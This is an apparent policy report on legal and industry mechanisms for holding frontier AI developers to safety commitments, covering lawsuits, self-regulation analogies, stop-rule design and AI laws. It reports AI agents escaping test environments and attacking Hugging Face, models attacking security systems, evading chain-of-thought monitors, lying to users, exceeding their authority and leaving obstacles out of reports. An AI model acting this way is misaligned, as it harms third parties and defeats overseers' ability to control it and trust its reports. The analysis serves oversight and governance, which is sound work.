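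Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC asked for marketing materials as well as records of incidents and safeguards. The agency can use these to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. A subpoena compels a company to produce evidence but doesn't accuse it of breaking the law, so the investigation may end without a case.

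AI Central reports that the agency also plans to demand evidence from METR. An outside assessor's records could prove that a developer broke a promise, but that possibility could also make developers more reluctant to give assessors access, unless the method already requires it.

Deception law protects people who rely on a company's claims, which leaves a gap where a shared method most needs legal backing. Customers may not care whether a developer kept a promise it made to governments at a summit, and the victim of a cyberattack aided by a developer's model may never have heard of that developer.

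### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two state laws that were not written for AI. One forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other forbids public nuisances, which harm a community or a considerable number of people.

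The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models in secure environments under constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack that its agents had already escaped, and it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

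The state emphasizes OpenAI's admission that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are company-reported incidents, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company for a problem "identified by every major AI lab", and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

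No court had ruled on any of this when IBTimes UK described the case. A judge would have to decide whether OpenAI's assurances were misleading and whether a company's unsafe testing can be a public nuisance. The first question matters more for a shared method, because a win for the state would show developers that prosecutors can use a published safety policy against a company that ignores it.

The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and it names two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two would together owe $400,000, which is very little for a company of that size. If it instead counted each of a million Californian users it found OpenAI had misled, they would owe $5 billion. There is precedent for a high count. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson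 after the trial judge had counted its misleading communications about pelvic mesh individually.

The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Giving up profits alone can't deter a breach, because a company that returns $0.57 billion one time in four still comes out ahead on average. An order about future conduct could cost much more. California wants the court to require monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. If OpenAI had to stop work on its next model for four months to comply, the delay would cost about $2.3 billion under the example's milder assumptions.

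Other plaintiffs have asked for broader orders. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that a group of non-profits has asked a California court to stop five developers from building more advanced models. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that motion was still pending when the non-profits sued. Eight states that sued OpenAI in October want an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that the models share human values. Judges rarely grant orders this broad, and nobody can yet prove that a model shares human values.

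State officials also have unusual leverage over OpenAI because it began as a non-profit. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped a plan to move control to its for-profit arm. In a letter that September, the two officials said that OpenAI's charitable mission obliges it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this, according to WTOP News' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025). They don't have this leverage over Google, Meta or SpaceX.

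### Negligence and the standard of care

A person harmed by a model can sue its developer for negligence. The victim has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. Wildeford explains that courts often judge what is reasonable by what similar companies do. Once most developers run a certain test before release, a developer that skips it looks careless.

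A developer can be liable for negligence even if it never agreed to use the shared method. If eight of ten frontier developers test whether their models help with cyberattacks and a ninth doesn't, a hospital attacked with the help of the ninth developer's model can cite the other eight as evidence that the ninth was careless.

Following the common method wouldn't always protect a developer from liability either. In a 1932 American case, a tugboat company lost cargo in a storm after failing to equip its boats with working radios. Few tugboat companies supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the company liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Developers that agree on weak tests could be held liable for the same reason.

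Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, includes negligence and gross negligence among its ten counts, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the suit also names Sam Altman personally and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. A case against an executive may deter more than the size of the fine suggests, because a fine that is trivial for the company can be serious for one person. But the suit mostly concerns ChatGPT's effect on its users, and no court has yet had to decide which dangerous-capability tests a careful frontier developer would run.

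Negligence lawsuits are slow, and they need a victim who can trace the harm to a particular model. They will be hard to use against a developer if an unknown attacker downloaded and changed its open-weight model. They also do nothing about a developer that skips a test and, by luck, causes no harm.

### The reward for vague promises

Deception law makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. If a developer promises 30 days of testing and delivers 20, it has made a false statement, but if it had said only that it was "committed to responsible testing", nobody could prove that it lied. A company's lawyers will therefore prefer the vague wording or, better still, no promise at all.

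AI Central notes that the White House Accord uses "should" throughout. A lawyer would have trouble proving that a company violated a provision worded that way. xAI dropped specific thresholds from its final safety framework in 2025. Whatever its reasons, that left less for anyone to sue over.

Reporting incidents carries a similar risk. California knows about the 80 losses of control because OpenAI admitted them. A developer that monitored its agents less closely might have found only ten and looked safer in court. Some developers will count fewer incidents if they conclude that counting them invites lawsuits.

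A shared method can counter both effects. If all members adopt the same precise wording, no single company takes on extra risk by being precise. Large customers can refuse vague wording in their contracts. The method could also count a missing number as a failure, so that withholding one has a consequence too. Prosecutors could help by announcing that they will seek lower penalties when a company promptly detects and reports its own breach, though a complete amnesty would let developers break the rules as long as they reported it.

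### Responsible Care

The US chemical industry adopted a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the industry's main trade association had to accept codes on pollution, safety and dealings with local communities, but the programme had no explicit penalties for ignoring them.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions: The Chemical Industry's Responsible Care Program*, compared members of the program with other chemical companies, using the toxic releases that US plants have to report to the government. Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suggested that some companies had joined for the good reputation and then done little to earn it. The comparison can't prove that joining made any company worse, because members chose to join and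 already differed from other companies, but it makes it hard to argue that the program's codes alone drove much improvement.

However, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants. An explosion harms the owner's staff and equipment, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. AI developers may likewise keep promises that protect their own systems and neglect those that protect other people.

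### Nuclear operators and stockbrokers

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island. They feared that another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Roughly every two years, INPO inspects each plant with a team that includes experienced staff from other companies, and rates it from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's.

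The industry's mutual insurer, which the power companies own, requires its members to belong to INPO and charges more for plants with poor ratings. INPO also has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant.

Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how peer pressure worked at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, only after the regulator had acted. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In 1987 the regulator shut it down after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that senior management was to blame, and the two top executives left. US reactors had far fewer emergency shutdowns in the decades after INPO began, but the regulator tightened its own rules over the same period, so nobody can say how much INPO contributed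 to the improvement.

FINRA, the stockbrokers' body, has a stronger sanction in expulsion. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to be a member, so an expelled firm loses its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA and hears appeals. Even with this backing, FINRA's power has limits. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred it from expelling one firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

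The threat doesn't stop all misconduct. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Around half of those who committed it lost their jobs, but 44% of these found another in the industry within a year. FINRA can bar an adviser for good, but for lesser offences the consequences depend largely on whether other firms will hire the offender.

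| What made the sanction work | INPO | FINRA | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member's failure hurts the others | Strongly | To some extent | To some extent: the FTC is investigating several companies |
| Regular inspection | Yes | Yes | Only at some companies, on different terms |
| Comparable results | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Public disciplinary records | No common grade |
| Money at stake | Insurance premiums | Fines | No agreed sum |
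| Something members can't do without | Insurance and a licence | The right to trade | None |
| A public authority in reserve | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | SEC | Courts and general law, mostly after the harm |

AI developers could create some of these conditions themselves. A common grade is the easiest to copy. An insurer modelled on the nuclear one would be harder, partly because Congress made the nuclear risk insurable in 1957 by limiting operators' liability, and AI developers have no such limit.

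Members could put money at stake without an insurer by each placing a deposit with a third party, which they would lose if an independent arbitrator found a breach. With embedded evaluators who caught nine breaches in ten, a deposit of about $0.63 billion would be enough to deter the breach in the milder case. American courts won't enforce a sum out of proportion to the likely harm, so the contract would have to justify the amount. The members would also have to agree on an arbitrator and give forfeited deposits to someone other than themselves, or each would gain by accusing its rivals.

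## When a model fails the evaluation or alignment research stalls

A developer can follow a shared method in good faith and still get a result it doesn't know how to act on. The model fails, or the tests can't show that it is safe, and nobody knows how to fix it. The pessimistic view of what happens next is an argument in five steps:

1. Capabilities keep advancing.
2. The method demands evidence of safety that alignment research can't yet supply.
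3. Each month of waiting costs the developer more.
4. Nobody can compel the developer to stop.
5. The developer therefore moves the threshold or deploys the model anyway.

### How well the argument holds up

Capabilities have kept advancing. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026, and by September it had placed GPT-6 Astra at the next level, "Critical". Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting software flaws, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6. A developer can't plan on progress slowing enough for alignment research to catch up, although that could happen.

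The claim about missing evidence is only partly right. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test in which models given very hard cyber tasks could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

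Passing an evaluation rules out only fairly common failures. If a model misbehaves in none of n independent tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. So 300 tests without a failure rule out a rate above 1%, but ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 tests. A developer whose agents carry out millions of tasks needs the stricter result, and even that assumes the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested.

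Reading a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, can reveal intentions that its actions don't, but this evidence may be getting less reliable. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw a need to audit alignment in ways that don't depend solely on the chain of thought. According to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. Under a shared method, developers can therefore reasonably be asked to show that a model behaves better than the last one, but research can't yet prove that serious failures are extremely rare.

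Developers can avoid part of this problem through containment, which means showing that a model can't do harm rather than that it won't. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access, citing "the current state of alignment research" as one reason (Business Standard, *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*). Containment works less well after release, because customers want agents that can use the internet.

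How much a delay hurts a developer depends on what else it has to sell. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, its customers could still use GPT-6 Astra. The next day the company announced a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie un model de inteligență artificială low-cost*. The delay would have hurt OpenAI much more if a rival had just overtaken it and it had nothing new to offer.

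Nobody compelled any of OpenAI's stops in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that when the company delayed Astra in August, a White House official said it had "voluntarily informed the administration".

Even so, the conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because a company's leaders can choose to accept the loss. OpenAI stopped several times in 2026, which counts against the strongest version of the argument. But no stop on a particular model or training run lasted much longer than seven weeks, and OpenAI remained a leading developer throughout. The argument is about a stall long enough for a rival to pull ahead, and no developer has publicly faced one.

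### What the escape clauses allow

Several developers have written into their safety frameworks what they may do if a rival is less careful. OpenAI's clause, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, applies when another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, provided that it:

- confirms that this has really happened
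- judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's

These conditions are better than none, and the public acknowledgement would let outsiders see that OpenAI had used the clause. But the last condition would still allow a large cut in safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 80 on some scale and a careless rival's scored 20, OpenAI could drop to 21 and still be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent that, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met that condition.

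Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was looser. It said the company's adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols", but it did not say how many organizations had to adopt them or require DeepMind to announce that it was relaxing a requirement. DeepMind has since replaced that version, but the company could still lower its security standard if other developers lowered theirs.

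Anthropic made the largest change. In February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it dropped its promise to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic would now not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it relies on published safety goals and regular risk reports.

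Anthropic reasoned that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. If the others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. Chris Painter of METR, who had read an early draft, worried that without a fixed threshold the danger could grow slowly, with no single moment that alarmed people.

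Both points have merit. A promise that a company expects to break is worth little, and Anthropic was open about withdrawing this one. But under the new condition, no developer would have to pause in a close race, because none would have a significant lead. Developers are most tempted to cut corners in close races, so that is when the promise would matter most.

OpenAI justified releasing Astra by arguing that its safeguards were good enough, rather than by relying on its escape clause. It had already announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment, though the GPT-6.2 card still used the High and Critical levels in November.

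### What developers did in 2026

OpenAI made all four of the decisions below itself, with the final say resting with its chief executive or a delegate.

| Decision | What triggered it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Training pause, July–August | The Hugging Face break-in, then signs that Astra might be Critical | Stronger isolation and monitoring; some training resumed after two weeks, the largest run on 28 August |
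| Delay of GPT-6 Astra, August | Evidence that it might be Critical in cybersecurity | OpenAI's judgement that its safeguards were sufficient; release in early September |
| Training pause, 20 September | A model used a network misconfiguration to get outside its closed environment | Repairs and tests by teams of AI agents; training resumed on 1 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, 28 September | Poor results on honesty and on staying within its authority | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November |

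A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. During one benchmark, it also found and used two unknown flaws that were not part of the test.

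OpenAI's April 2025 framework called for halting further development of a Critical model until the company had specified the safeguards that level required. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, wrote stricter requirements and then judged that it had met them, all within about a month. It said from the start that it would eventually release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The delay probably made Astra safer, but it only postponed a release that OpenAI already planned.

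The version on general sale refuses advanced tasks such as writing proof-of-concept attacks, and OpenAI first gave those abilities only to a small group of testers. In tests with prompts designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would still have about a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. OpenAI also uses filters and account monitoring to catch such users, so the restriction depends heavily on how well those work.

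GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer acting on a bad alignment result. Fladgate reports that testers found it adept at lying to users. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that it failed safety and alignment tests, including on honesty.

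It is harder to tell whether 6.1's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, met the same bar. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that 6.1 fell short on staying within its authorisation and on reporting its work to users. According to 6.2's system card, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That sounds like part of the problem that stopped 6.1. 6.2 may have been much better than 6.1 and only slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra, but without a published pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether that is what happened or whether OpenAI lowered the bar. Bloomberg also notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut.

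OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Teams of AI agents looked for ways out of its training environment and found unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws they found, and that it found no route agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. It published this account in *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

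Anthropic also paused some of its training in 2026. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic maintained that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that had led OpenAI to stop. The two companies stopped for different reasons and without a common rule, so neither could count on the other to wait.

### Should developers slow down together?

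In his September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei asked AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly, Fladgate reports. His reasons were the Hugging Face incident, the harm that swarms of misaligned agents could do, and the growing use of AI to build better AI. He proposed embedded evaluators, common safety standards among the leading developers, and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments.

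This fits with Anthropic's decision seven months earlier to drop its pause pledge. If the problem with stopping is that rivals continue, the solution is for them to stop too. A joint slowdown makes waiting easier because no participant loses customers to another. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the call. Axios had reported in August that the frontier companies had already jointly signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", but noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

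A slowdown also delays the benefits of better models, such as new medicines and cheaper software. Suppose a month's delay costs society $20 billion and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points. That is a small reduction, but delay alone doesn't achieve it. If researchers learn nothing during the month, the developer takes the same risk a month later.

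The case for a slowdown is strongest when developers know how they will use the time. During its summer pause, OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first, so that this research could resume while other training waited. A general slowdown without such a plan is harder to defend, especially if alignment researchers need to study the newest models.

Opponents also fear losing ground to China, which would happen if American companies slowed down for longer than their lead. Musk suggested that "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" help test rivals' models, but Rubio-Licht expects it will be hard to get them to cooperate.

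US President Donald Trump has shown no interest in organizing one, and dismissed safety warnings as a "hoax" in his speech to the UN General Assembly in September. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also opposes new regulation and calls warnings of human extinction unscientific, yet he said that labs unable to contain their experiments should shut down rather than ship unsafe products. That is close to a stop rule, and suggests people who reject a general slowdown may still accept a stop after a specific failure.

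### Designing a stop rule

A stop rule is an advance commitment to halt training or release if a specified result occurs, and to resume only under specified conditions. OpenAI already has a narrow one. If its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The default is to stop, and anyone who wants to continue has to show why. The draft below applies the same principle to a whole model. Its numbers are illustrative.

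| Part of the rule | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A score above a danger threshold without the required safeguards; any confirmed escape or attempt to disable monitoring; a required test with no usable result |
| First response | Training and tool use stop within one hour, for up to 14 days |
| Decision-maker | The head of safety, an independent board member and an outside assessor; none has pay that depends on sales |
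| Scope | Training, internal use and release of the model and of any version derived from it |
| Public notice | Within three days of a stop and at least three days before work resumes |
| Conditions for resuming | A known cause, a fix that someone else has checked, and a pass on new test questions |
| Rivals | Receive the technical finding within a week, test their own models for the same fault and publish the result |

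Warning signs as well as disasters should trigger a stop. In its report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. A sensitive trigger causes false alarms, so the first stop should be short and automatic.

The mechanism for stopping a model also has to work. Fladgate reports that an automated kill switch at OpenAI failed on 20 September and that the model ran for more than two hours until engineers shut it down by hand. Developers should test the switch regularly and treat a failed test as a trigger for stopping.

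Any one of the three decision-makers should be able to order the two-week stop, but extending it should take a majority. Suppose each of them overlooks a real danger 30% of the time, independently of the others. They would fail to stop a dangerous model about 3% of the time if one vote is enough, and about 22% of the time if two are needed. But if each also raises a false alarm over 10% of safe models, they would stop 27% of safe models under the one-vote rule and 3% under the majority rule. The one-vote rule is therefore better for a two-week stop, which is a fairly small burden on the developer. After two weeks of investigation, the three should make fewer mistakes, and requiring a majority prevents one person's mistake from imposing a long stop on the developer.

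When one developer stops because of a fault in its model, each rival would test for the same fault and apply its own stop rule, without having to promise to stop too. This avoids most of the antitrust risk of a joint pause. Rivals could still take customers from the developer that stopped, unless their models have the same fault and they have to stop as well. Models trained in similar ways may well share alignment faults.

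The hardest case is when a developer can't meet the conditions because nobody knows how to fix the fault. An open-ended stop would put the developer under growing pressure to abandon the rule. The rule could instead allow narrower uses that need less evidence, such as running the model offline, without tools, for a few hundred vetted researchers. Each wider use would need its own evidence. The developer would earn some money and could keep studying the fault, while the public would not yet depend on a model its maker couldn't control.

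### How a stop rule fails

The easiest way for a developer to avoid having to stop is to change the threshold after seeing the result. Grok 4 exceeded limits in xAI's draft framework, and the final version left those limits out. To prevent this, the parties can fix the thresholds before training starts and apply any change only to the next model. If a test turns out to be faulty, an outside assessor should be able to approve a correction, and both the old and new results should be published.

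Repeating the test until the model passes has the same effect as lowering the threshold. A model that should fail, and does so 80% of the time, has about a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The developer should therefore have to publish every attempt and explain what it changed between them.

Exceptions can also end a stop. OpenAI sensibly restarted its work after the Hugging Face incident one workload at a time. But suppose a stop covers 20 kinds of work and staff approve two exceptions a week. After ten weeks nothing is on hold, although nobody has decided to end the stop. Describing a stop as temporary makes this hard to notice. OpenAI will keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company hasn't described those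 safeguards. Exceptions should expire after 30 days unless the decision-makers renew them, and the developer should publish a running list of them.

OpenAI has made one useful change. It now includes attacks on its own defences by teams of AI agents in the safety cases it uses to decide whether frontier training can proceed, according to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If OpenAI published a summary of each one, outsiders could at least see what it had relied on when it resumed training.

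If a developer is only barred from releasing a failed model, it can still use the model internally. OpenAI used GPT-6.2 Astra inside the company before releasing it, and Astra is the company's first released model to reach its High threshold for AI self-improvement. Suppose a model like that makes research 1.5 times as fast. If a developer withholds it from customers for six months but gives it to its own researchers, they do nine months' work in that time. The developer would appear to be waiting while it used the failed model to build the next one faster. The rule should therefore limit a failed model to work on finding and fixing its own faults, and the outside assessor should be able to check the usage logs.

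## Turning a voluntary method into law

Lawmakers can build on a voluntary method in four ways. They can require a developer to follow the framework it has published, treat following an agreed code as evidence that it has met a legal duty, require outside audits, or let a government block a release. These options leave the developer with different amounts of control. A developer still chooses the thresholds if it only has to follow its own framework, but it loses the final say over a release that a government can block.

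### California: keep your own framework

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

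A developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. xAI's removal of specific thresholds in 2025 would probably have been legal under this rule.

The first public test of the law came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaching it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as High in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards to keep the model from acting against its developer, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and it called the wording ambiguous. There is no known ruling on the allegation. California sued OpenAI that November over other events, but it relied on older, more general laws.

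The dispute shows the main weakness of this kind of law. The company wrote the rule, so it can offer the most authoritative reading of what the rule meant. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small compared with the roughly $570 million that a large developer saved by skipping a month of testing in the earlier example.

### The EU: follow the code or prove you don't need it

The EU's AI Act directly requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure their models. The Code of Practice describes one way to do this, and developers can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act. A developer that refuses to sign the Code has the same duties but must convince the European Commission that its own methods are adequate.

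The list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list.

Signing the code doesn't protect a company that then ignores it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. The Act doesn't require the Commission's approval before release, so this power is most useful once a model is on sale.

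For a company with annual revenue of $68 billion, Anthropic's pace in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, well above the $570 million gained by skipping a month of testing. But if the company saw only a one-in-four chance of paying the fine, the expected cost would be about $510 million, and skipping the testing would still be slightly profitable.

The EU lets developers define their own risk tiers, but an official can now reject them, which is the main advance on California's law. How well this power works depends heavily on whether the Commission has enough technical staff to argue with a frontier developer about its tests.

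### Illinois, New York and the market for auditors

Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, a frontier safety bill, in 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes a federal law, names SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as the foundation for national rules. Those rules would include a yearly outside audit of large developers. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit, so that part of the plan appears to come from Illinois.

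An audit makes it harder for a developer to ignore its framework, but it doesn't improve the framework. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's plan for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that the proposed audit would test whether a company followed its own framework, but not whether its public reports were complete or whether it had good reasons for what it withheld. Cohere, whose framework scored 8% in the SaferAI study, could pass such an audit perfectly.

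New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's, which has no such ban. The amended law creates an office to oversee developers, who must report an incident within 72 hours.

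| Law | Who is covered | In force | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; framework duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 operations, whatever the developer's revenue | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
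| New York RAISE Act | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with more than $500 million in annual revenue | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

When a law requires audits, someone has to decide who is fit to carry them out. Two California bills introduced in 2025 took different approaches to this. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence and a way to report misconduct. SB 813, in its original form, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies that certify models. If a certified model later injured someone, its developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court.

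That defence would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification without forcing them to. But it would also have made them look for the most lenient certifier, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did. A victim could also have lost a case because someone else had performed a test badly. If a certificate counted as evidence of care but didn't settle the case, developers would still have most of the incentive, and the court could still examine the test.

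### Federal bills after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so Democrats would need as many as 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Bills also expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors of the two bills below will have to reintroduce them.

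| | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as introduced | American AI Security Act | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The developer; outside auditors check that it follows its framework, and licensed verifiers assess the largest companies | The National Security Agency (NSA) | The developer, with regular reviews by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
| Who can stop a release | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | The government, if the developer doesn't carry out the NSA's recommendations | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
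| State law | Bars new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | No known override | Overrides some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes three levels of duty. Every developer above 10^26 operations would publish a report on each new model. A "large" developer, with at least $1 billion of AI spending and more than $50 million of revenue over three years, would also publish a framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. A developer with at least $10 billion of spending and more than $5 billion of revenue would have to give a licensed verifier access to its unredacted records at any time.

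The verifier would ask whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This goes further than checking whether a company kept its own promises, but two honest verifiers could easily disagree about how to weigh a new medicine against a small chance of an epidemic. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's training, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding.

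Ordinary breaches would cost up to $1 million per violation per day, so a single violation lasting a year could cost $365 million. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, which would exceed the $570 million gain from a month's release after 57 days. The government would almost certainly notice such a breach.

OpenAI backed the bill's audit requirement in September, the first time it had supported a federal mandate of that kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But the bill's final form is uncertain. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan is adding audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, and may go ahead without Obernolte. She has published an outline of the changes but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case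 for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Of the three proposals, only the American AI Security Act would require a government test before every covered release. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. The technology news site MeriTalk reports that the NSA would have 30 days to examine a model for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers, and could take 30 more. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

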